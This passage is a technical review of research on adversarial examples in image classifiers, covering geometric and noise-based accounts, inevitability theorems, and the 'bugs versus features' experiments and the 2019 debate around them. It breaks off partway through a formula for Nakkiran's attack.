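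Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks in three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. On this task, increasing that distance therefore requires lowering the error rate.

The same is not true of handwritten digits, as Gilmer and colleagues themselves showed. MNIST images vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction. They took the direction in which digits vary most and defined a hypothetical set of errors as everything beyond a certain point. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so its errors were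 about five times closer than they had to be. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were farther away, at an estimated average distance of 5.0, so accuracy does not determine the distance.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the same kind of argument to photographs. They measured errors on noisy copies of an image, made by adding to every pixel value a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier's boundary near the image is flat and a share μ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

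d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is much further from the original, at 5.54, because 3,072 small changes add up. So if 1% of the noisy copies fool the classifier, there is an error about 24 times closer to the original than the copies are.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the two distances were close. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula's prediction was based only on the poodle errors, so it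 didn't cover this one, but the example shows that noise which exposes one kind of error can give little idea of how close the nearest error of any kind is.

They also prove that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean image an attacker starts from, for which the only evidence is the measurements. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception to the pattern in those measurements, because it became more robust to small perturbations without becoming any better at classifying noisy digits.

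The link with noise is useful because testing in noise is much easier than finding the strongest attack, and it can catch a defence that only hides its gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none reduced errors in noise. Testing in noise doesn't replace testing on other kinds of damage. An adversarially trained network was 55% accurate on pictures with severely altered contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

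If adversarial examples follow from errors in noise, we still need to know why networks make those errors. Training on noisy pictures doesn't eliminate the errors. One CIFAR-10 network trained that way classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of new ones with the same amount of noise.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Several theorems from this period apply to every possible classifier. Whether they rule out a robust one depends on what they assume about images.

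Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat a picture with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. One of their theorems is about a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. If the pictures that really belong to this class fill at least a fraction

½ · exp(−πε²)

of the cube, then at least one of them is within an L2 distance ε of a point that the classifier puts in another class. A stronger theorem extends this to nearly all pictures in the class, provided that they aren't packed too densely into a small part of the cube. Both theorems assume that the classifier has to label every point, including static. A classifier that could answer "don't know" would escape them, although an attacker could then try to push pictures into "don't know".

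But for the theorem to guarantee an error within the common L2 bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a class would have to fill 23% of the cube, which ten separate classes can't all do. At the L∞ bound of 8/255, each class would have to fill almost half. Real classes are far smaller, because nearly every point in the cube looks like static. Suppose the pictures of cats filled a region in which each of the 3,072 values could vary over a tenth of its scale. That region would be one part in 10³⁰⁷² of the cube, and the theorem would guarantee an error only within a distance of about 47, in a cube whose opposite corners are 55 apart.

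Despite their theorems, Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how changes are measured. They add that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. They also doubt that dimension is the main problem. Like Tanay and Griffin, they enlarged MNIST digits, and they proved that turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels makes no real difference to the best robustness any classifier could achieve. They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 pictures of nearly the same dimension (3,136 values against 3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, and they attribute this to the greater complexity of the pictures.

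*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes, more realistically, that pictures come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. The generator is smooth, meaning that moving the list by a distance t moves the picture by at most L · t. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, at least 83% of them lie within 2L of a picture that the classifier labels differently. The length of a typical picture grows with √d, so this distance is relatively small when d is large and L isn't.

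Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for a quarter of pictures, a change of at most 10% of the picture's length must be enough to fool any classifier. The corresponding figure was about 0.02% for the ordinary networks they tested and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Even if this 10% limit is correct, it allows a network 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one, and it can't explain why existing networks are so much worse.

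Both groups also define adversarial examples differently, counting any change in the classifier's label within the distance, whether or not the true class has changed. By this definition, even a perfect classifier would have adversarial examples wherever a picture of one class is close to a picture of another. This hardly matters for the tiny perturbations researchers normally use, but it matters a great deal for a change of a tenth of a picture's length.

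People are classifiers too, so the theorems must also apply to them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if it takes large changes to fool people, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large d, so human robustness would be evidence against the theorem's assumptions. Similarly, if people can classify photographs correctly under every perturbation of 8/255, then a robust classifier exists and adversarial examples aren't inevitable at that bound. This argument remains conditional because nobody has been able to search for the perturbations most likely to fool a person.

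Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, accept that their limit also applies to people. They consider all possible images of a given size and any class that contains no more than half of them. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, their formula implies that changing about 370 of the 50,176 pixels is enough to move 99% of the images in such a class out of it. But a change to a small share of the pixels can still be easy to see, like the parachute outline that Dai and Gifford draw over a photograph. The 99% is also a share of all the images the classifier would put in the class, and photographs are a vanishingly small part of those. The title is true of the class as a whole, but it implies very little about how robust a classifier can be on photographs.

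### The images a network accepts

The theorems above are about the space of all images or the distribution of real ones. Salvatore and colleagues study something that depends on the network, namely how much of the space it claims for each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all images to which it gives more than 90% probability of being a cat:

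{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(cat | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Most images in this set look nothing like a cat, as one would expect from the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues.

They sample the set by starting from an image of static, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then use gradient ascent, which works much like PGD aimed at "cat" but with no limit on the total change, and stop once the probability of "cat" passes 90%. They draw up to a million samples this way.

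They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction accounts for most of the variance. The ratio cannot exceed the number of values in the image.

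| Images accepted by | Values per image | Participation ratio | Same ratio for real photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the 90% threshold with a similarity score of 0.6. They also tried a caption of random letters, and the set of images matching it had about the same participation ratio as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

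Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that networks accept exponentially more images as cats than people would, and call this "exponential misalignment". This suggests a simple explanation of adversarial examples. If the cat region spreads through almost the whole space, then every picture of a dog or a truck is close to it.

They derived two predictions, that networks with a lower participation ratio have higher robust accuracy and that their regions are further from a random starting point. Both predictions held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The average squared distance from static to the region was about 600 for the networks with the lowest ratios and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Distances from real photographs of other classes followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. A smaller set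 of ImageNet networks gave similar results.

The samples from standard networks all looked like static, but a few from one network with a robust accuracy of 71% were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse. These came from classes with participation ratios of only 80, 133 and 140.

### What the measurements can establish about cause

In their title, Salvatore and colleagues present fixing the misalignment as a requirement for solving adversarial examples, and they describe the misalignment as what they "believe to be the fundamental raison d'etre" of the problem. Elsewhere they more cautiously call fixing it a "likely prerequisite". The evidence better supports this weaker claim, though it also needs some qualification.

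The participation ratio of 3,060 largely reflects the starting points. Pure static varies equally in all directions, so a million samples would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A tiny change to static is enough for a standard network to classify it as a cat, so the finished samples are still almost entirely static. The measurement is good evidence that almost any random image has accepted images close to it. It is weaker evidence about the overall shape of the accepted region, because the ascent stops as soon as it enters the region.

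In the strict mathematical sense, the cat region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if it gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat, it gives more than 90% to every image close enough to it, in every direction. People's set of cats also has full dimension in this sense, since they still recognise a cat after any sufficiently faint change to the picture. Networks differ in how evenly the samples spread out. Salvatore and colleagues measured the human side from photographs of each class, without sampling everything that a person would accept. That was a reasonable substitute, but it means they compared photographs of a class with samples of everything a network accepts.

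The choice of threshold also affects the comparison between networks. Standard networks often classify ordinary test pictures with 95% confidence or more, while robust ones have about 60% to 70% confidence on those they classify correctly. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore inside a standard network's cat region but outside a robust network's. Part of the difference in participation ratio could come from using a threshold that robust networks typically don't reach even when they classify a picture correctly. The threshold is stricter still for CLIP, because real photographs score only about 0.3 against a simple caption.

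The second prediction is not a fully independent test of the first, because the distance and the participation ratio both come from the same kind of ascent. A short ascent leaves the samples close to static, so the distance is small and the ratio is high, while a longer ascent gives the network more chance to shape the samples. The distance's correlation with robust accuracy was also to be expected, because a short distance from a photograph to another class's region is nearly the definition of vulnerability to adversarial examples.

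Salvatore and colleagues say that they demonstrate a causal relationship in a toy model, where the accepted region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For D = 3,072, they report that this falls from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension. But the fall depends on the ellipsoids being large. If R is zero, the formula gives 512 whatever the value of d, and a full-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 is still at 468. So a high dimension doesn't bring the region close unless the region is also big. Even the figure of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255. The model shows that large, high-dimensional regions are closer to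 random points than thin ones, which is some way from explaining why a change too faint to notice is enough.

One of the 18 networks counts against the idea that robustness requires low dimension. It has a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog region's ratio is barely below the average of 3,060 for the standard network, which has a robust accuracy of 0%. A network can evidently gain a lot of robustness while some of its regions stay close to the maximum ratio. Salvatore and colleagues could reply that 43% is far from solving the problem, and that the most robust networks do have much lower ratios. That is fair, but it limits the claim to the last part of the improvement in robustness, where there are few networks to compare.

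Adversarial training could also produce the correlation even if dimension has no causal role. It makes a network's output change less in response to small changes in the input. An attacker then needs a larger perturbation, which raises robust accuracy, and gradient ascent has to move further from the static, which can lower the participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues count it as support that the pattern appeared although nobody had trained any of these networks to have a low dimension. But this also means that nobody has yet tested the effect of changing the dimension deliberately. A direct test would be to train networks to reject static and other meaningless images, without showing them any adversarial examples, until their participation ratios fell to a few hundred. If strong attacks then failed much more often, that would support the causal claim. If the networks were still as easy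 to fool, the large regions would more likely be another effect of whatever makes networks fragile.

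## The mislabelled training set and the claim that adversarial examples are features

Networks make errors much closer to real pictures than the geometry of high-dimensional space requires, so geometry alone can't explain these errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the explanation lies in the data. It claims that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that predict the class, that networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive, and that attackers fool networks by altering them. The paper's best-known evidence is that a network trained on pictures whose labels look wrong to people still learned to classify ordinary pictures.

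### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. How furry an animal looks is one feature, and a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody could put into words is another. They scale each feature so that its average is zero and its variance is one. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define:

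- Useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. E denotes the average over the data, so a useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
- Robustly useful: E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ. The feature still tends to match the label after an attacker has done their worst.
- Useful but non-robust: the first condition holds with ρ clearly above zero, but the second fails for every γ, even zero.

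Suppose a classifier has two features for telling cats (+1) from dogs (−1), the shape of the ears and a faint speckle in the fur. Each feature averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, and individual animals scatter independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both features therefore have a usefulness of 0.8. Suppose an attacker can shift the ear feature by only 0.1 but the speckle feature by 2. The attack lowers the usefulness of the ears to 0.7 and that of the speckle to −1.2, so the speckle now points to the wrong class.

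| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ears only | 91% | 88% |
| Ears plus speckle | 97% | 28% |

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it favours the second classifier. Adversarial training favours the first.

Any function counts as a feature, so the output of an accurate but fragile network is itself a useful, non-robust feature, and one such network is enough to show that these features exist. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge a loophole that the researcher Gabriel Goh pointed out. The sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. The definitions therefore can't show that small perturbations contain information about the classes, so the argument depends on the experiments.

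### A training set that makes networks more robust

If networks are fragile because of features in the data, removing those features should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Take a training picture, say of a cat, and record the values in the robust network's second-to-last layer, which are the features it uses to classify.
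2. Take another training picture at random, say of a truck, and alter it by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values.
3. Label the result "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Once every picture has gone through these steps, train a new network on the new set in the ordinary way and test it on ordinary pictures.

Because the starting picture is chosen at random, whatever remains of the truck has no consistent relation to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

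| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack, L2 bound 0.25 | Attack, L2 bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

So choosing different training pictures can by itself make an ordinarily trained network considerably more robust, but the network still lacks most of the robustness of the adversarially trained one.

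Later tests found lower robust accuracy under other attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack and reported a robust accuracy of about 19% at an L2 bound of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only about 12% at an L∞ bound of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

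Li and colleagues conclude that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues think instead that the procedure fails to remove the non-robust features. They used the network trained on robustified pictures as the filter for a second round, and the resulting pictures looked like their random starting points, much as pictures from an ordinary network do. They argue that robust features can be built out of many non-robust ones, so a new network can learn the non-robust ones even from pictures that a robust network produced.

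### Pictures with the wrong labels

The second construction tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify with:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class and use PGD to make the network see that class. On CIFAR-10, the L2 bound was 0.5, or about two steps in each pixel value if the change is spread evenly.
3. Label the altered picture with the target class.
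4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, any class could be the target. In the deterministic version, the target was always the next class on the list, so every picture labelled "frog" showed a dog. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

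| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Other groups have repeated the experiment successfully. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) reports 77.1% and 42.8%. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on a newer set of pictures, in case years of tuning had fitted models to the standard test set, and the networks scored 55% and 44%.

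### Robust feature leakage

The deterministic version is the stricter test, as the cat and dog example shows. With random targets, half of the cats and half of the dogs get the label "cat", so ear shape starts out unrelated to the label. But the attack pushes every feature it can towards the target, including the ears, which it can move by 0.1. With y as the new label, the average of y · f(x) is therefore 0.1 for the ears and 2 for the speckle. A network could learn a little about ears from this set and use it on ordinary pictures, so non-robust features wouldn't fully explain its success.

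Researchers call this robust feature leakage. Goh devised a way to measure it and, according to Ilyas and colleagues, found that leakage alone can produce a small amount of test accuracy on the random set. One of Ilyas and colleagues' controls also suggests that leakage occurs. When they made the random set by attacking an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on that set still scored 25.2%. Attacks on an adversarially trained network can exploit few non-robust features, so much of that score probably comes from robust ones.

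With deterministic targets, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog. The ears average −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, and the speckle averages −0.8 + 2 = 1.2. Leakage makes the ears slightly less misleading, but they still indicate the wrong class. A network that learned only from the ears would misclassify 91% of ordinary pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) write that they designed the deterministic set largely for this reason.

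This set also shows which kind of feature the new network relies on more. On CIFAR-10, the network gave 43.7% of ordinary test pictures the correct label and 16.2% the next label on the list, which is the label a network relying on visible content would choose. When Ilyas and colleagues made the set by attacking a robust network, the new network labelled only 5.8% correctly and gave 65.5% the next label. The drop from 63.3% to 43.7% therefore doesn't measure the size of the leakage, because visible features lead to wrong labels in the set that gave 43.7%, whereas they are nearly uninformative in the set that gave 63.3%.

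### From learning to features

In the deterministic version, the new network is never trained on a correctly labelled picture. To do better than chance on ordinary pictures, it must have learned a relation between picture and label that also holds for them. Relying on the visible content of its training pictures would lead it to the wrong class, so the relation must come from the perturbations. These must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class. Since a small change was enough to insert the patterns, a small change can also reverse them, so they are non-robust.

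Suppose the first network had been vulnerable only because an accident of training led it to give weight to a third feature, unrelated to cats or dogs. The attack would have altered that feature, the new network would have learned it, and its test score would have been no better than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues use a similar example to make this argument, which counts against overfitting, proposed by Tanay and Griffin, as a complete explanation.

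However, the experiment doesn't establish that every adversarial perturbation contains useful patterns, because a network can learn from a training set in which only some do. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes in a footnote, and Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing.

The experiment also doesn't show that people can't understand the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle "and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a pattern can have a recognisable shape even if it is too faint to notice. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks can reveal such a shape, for example the outline of a frog.

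### Why adversarial examples transfer

If the patterns are in the data, two networks trained on the same task will probably learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that alters them will affect both networks. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' examples carried over between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, and why different models often choose the same wrong class. The linear account attributes that agreement on the wrong class to a shared linear component.

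Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the deterministic set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network). ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that learned the most from this set. The pattern also held when only attacks that produced the intended wrong class counted as successful. But five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

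Crawford and colleagues have stronger evidence because they directly varied whether perturbations transfer between networks. Using Nakkiran's method, they made perturbations that fool one network but not copies of it trained from different random starting points. Networks trained on these perturbations scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with deterministic ones. So the networks didn't learn to classify from perturbations that don't transfer, as the feature account predicts.

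### How a perturbation could contain the data

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which two classes form bell-shaped clouds centred on opposite points. The most accurate classifier gives each direction a weight equal to the class average divided by the variance. Suppose the classes average ±1 in one direction, with a variance of 1, and ±0.1 in another, with a variance of 0.01. The two directions are equally informative because the class averages are one standard deviation from zero in both. But the weights are 1 and 10, so a given change in the second direction moves the classifier's score ten times as far.

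They prove that training against a weak L2 attacker has nearly the same effect as replacing each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the perturbation bound grows. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier no longer favours the fragile direction, but its accuracy on ordinary data falls from 92% to 86%. Tanay and Griffin had also noticed that directions with little variance make a classifier vulnerable. The difference is that in this example the direction is truly informative, so more data wouldn't persuade the classifier to ignore it.

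This explains why a classifier would rely on fragile patterns, but not why a new one could learn them from wrongly labelled pictures. Kumano and colleagues prove that it can, for networks with one hidden layer and training pictures that are nearly at right angles to one another. After long training, such a network classifies a new picture z by the sign of

λ₁y₁(x₁·z) + λ₂y₂(x₂·z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N·z)

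Here the x's are the N training pictures, the y's are their labels (+1 or −1) and the λ's are positive weights. In effect, the network compares z with every training picture and adds up the results. The gradient with respect to z is λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + …. The perturbation can therefore look like noise even though it is a weighted sum of all the training pictures of cats and dogs, with one class added and the other subtracted.

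The score of a new network trained on the perturbed pictures has two parts. One comes from the pictures themselves, whose contributions largely cancel when the labels are random. The other comes from the perturbations, which all push towards the original network's score. With enough pictures, the second part dominates, and the new network agrees with the original on any test picture that doesn't closely resemble a few of the training pictures.

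The proof covers perturbations about √N times smaller than usual, where N is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, that means over 200 times smaller, ignoring constants. The proof also covers only random target labels. For labels that are always wrong, Kumano and colleagues must also assume that ordinary networks focus on non-robust features, which is much of what the deterministic experiment was meant to show.

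Their experiments go beyond the proof, with mixed results. They added perturbations to random noise instead of real images, so that the new network could not learn from the visible picture. With perturbations from the L2 attack, it scored 27.9% on MNIST, well above the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, it scored 10.2%. They suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for a network to learn patterns that carry over to them. The theory explains how perturbations can contain class information, but the evidence that they do so in photographs still comes mainly from perturbing real photographs.

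Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that for data with a particular structure, standard training mainly learns the non-robust feature, while adversarial training strengthens the robust one. The proof supports the account of training, but it assumes that the data contain both kinds of feature, so it can't confirm that photographs have this structure.

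*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric explanation of the same experiment. In a simplified version, all natural pictures lie on a thin, flat sheet. A network's boundary runs close to the sheet, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the pictures of guacamole. An attack pushes each cat down through the boundary and labels it "guacamole", and pushes each guacamole up and labels it "cat". A new network can fit these displaced pictures with nearly the same boundary as the first, which puts the original cats on the cat side.

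On this view, the new network learns from the perturbations where the boundary was, and they needn't contain anything that resembles a cat. This is consistent with the formal definition, because height above the boundary is a function that predicts the class and that a small change can reverse. But it challenges the more natural reading, that the network has found a faint but real pattern in the picture. The test accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which account is right.

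### Useful for what kind of training?

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should help with more than learning from labels. They studied three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture as a pair, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They applied these methods to robust and non-robust training sets made by matching a network's internal values, as in Ilyas and colleagues' first construction. They trained a linear classifier on the representations each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original pictures.

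On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all kinds of training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between models with different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models given different kinds of training, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

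The images themselves may explain part of the first result. A picture labelled "cat" in the non-robust set may still look like a truck, and nothing obvious would make a network that learns without labels use a faint pattern instead of the truck. But Li and colleagues also made sets from the non-robust features of a contrastive network. On such a set made from real images, contrastive learning reached 41.8% and training with labels only 22.2%. Learning without labels can evidently pick up faint patterns, and the two kinds of training seem to favour different ones.

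This narrows the feature account but doesn't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and by that definition a feature remains useful even if other training methods ignore it. Li and colleagues used a stricter standard and didn't test the relabelled sets. Their results do undermine the idea that any network trained on the same pictures will learn the same fragile patterns, whatever the training method. The explanation of transfer is therefore best supported for networks that learn in similar ways.

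### How many adversarial examples use features

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks exploit shared features. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how much it changed the average output of four other networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near one means the picture also changed class for the other networks, while a value near zero suggests the attack exploited a quirk of the original network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

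For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful examples scored below 0.1 under an L∞ bound of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at the usual bound of 8/255. Weak attacks thus often rely on quirks, while nearly all successful attacks at the usual bound also affect the copies. For an adversarially trained network, the share below 0.1 was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

The measure relies on the assumption that whatever identical copies share is a feature of the data, though a flaw in their common design would give the same result. Training on non-transferable perturbations gave near-chance scores, which supports the assumption. But the percentages depend on the threshold, and Crawford and colleagues themselves think bugs and features lie on a continuum.

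### The same experiment on medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. In every set, the new network scored well above chance. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with nine classes, its average accuracy across the classes was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. The experiment didn't use deterministic targets, so leakage may account for part of the scores.

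Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On unaltered PathMNIST images, the ordinary network was more accurate (88.55% against 76.08%). On images with added blur, noise, compression and similar damage, its accuracy fell to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network's fell to 45.78%. The pattern was similar in three of the other four datasets, but adversarial training didn't help on damaged images in the last, which contains chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. They used only artificial damage, and they note that images from other hospitals or scanners would better test whether a feature useful on one dataset remains useful in practice.

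## The 2019 exchange over bugs and features, and what its authors said they had not claimed

Ilyas and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* on 6 May 2019. On 6 August, after another researcher had built adversarial examples that contain no useful features, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. Their statement appeared in a discussion of the paper in Distill, an online journal of machine-learning research.

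### Six comments and a reply

Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised the discussion as an experiment in publishing. They invited comments from researchers already working on the results and from other experts, and Ilyas and colleagues replied to each comment before publication. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some commenters spent weeks repeating the experiments and running new ones, using the code, models and datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had released.

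Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh were both sceptical at first of the experiment that used relabelled pictures, but each independently replicated it. None of the commenters reported a failed replication, so the argument was about what the results meant.

The six comments raised different points. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version of the random-target experiment, but found no sign of this leakage in the deterministic version, where each picture gets the next label on the list. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that fragile features are one case of a wider problem, models' reliance on superficial patterns. Reiichiro Nakano showed that adversarial training makes a network better at style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting.

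Eric Wallace questioned whether the relabelling experiment was special. He trained new networks on pictures that another network had misclassified, using the wrong answers as labels, and they still learned something that helped them classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues (listed as Engstrom and colleagues on their joint reply) answered that the new network learns the features the old one used. For example, a moderately accurate network might label a picture of a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs. A network trained on that label will also learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real ones.

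That seems right, but it also means that learning from wrong labels isn't enough to show that a feature is fragile, since a green background is easy to see and hard to remove with a small perturbation. The relabelled adversarial examples are better evidence because only a small perturbation connects each picture to its new label.

Wallace's comment also raised the possibility that the new network copies the old one, just as a linear classifier can be recovered from its outputs on enough random points. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures. If it copies features, they said, that is their own hypothesis, because copied features could help on new pictures only if they were already useful.

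### Two worlds

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes two possible worlds, a contrast that came from Ilyas and colleagues. In World 1, adversarial examples are bugs because they exploit directions that are irrelevant to the classes, such as a pattern that happened to get a large weight in training. In World 2, they are features because they exploit directions that help to classify ordinary pictures, so a perturbation that changes the label from "dog" to "cat" uses directions that help to identify cats.

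Engstrom and colleagues point out that World 1 would be good news, because better models that overfit less might become robust without anyone aiming for robustness. In World 2, a model can be free of bugs and still be easy to fool, because it has correctly learned patterns that people don't use.

Many readers took "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" to be claiming that we live only in World 2, and its wording, including the title, encouraged that reading. In the abstract, Ilyas and colleagues write that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to non-robust features, and in the introduction they call vulnerability "a direct result" of models' sensitivity to features that generalise well. They also distinguish their account from earlier ones by saying that it treats perturbations as useful features "rather than statistical anomalies".

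But the relabelling experiment doesn't require choosing between the worlds, because a network can be vulnerable to both bugs and features. Which one is involved depends on the particular perturbation. For the same picture of a dog, one perturbation might insert patterns typical of cats and another might exploit a quirk of one network.

### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran set out to find perturbations of the second sort. When PGD changes a dog into an airplane, it may make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. The blue is a feature of the target class, and other networks would react to it too. Nakkiran therefore trained ten more networks for the same task, from different random starting points, and changed each step of the attack to

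xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ − α · [ ∇ₓ L(f, xₜ, target) + average over i of ∇ₓ L(fᵢ, xₜ, y) ] )

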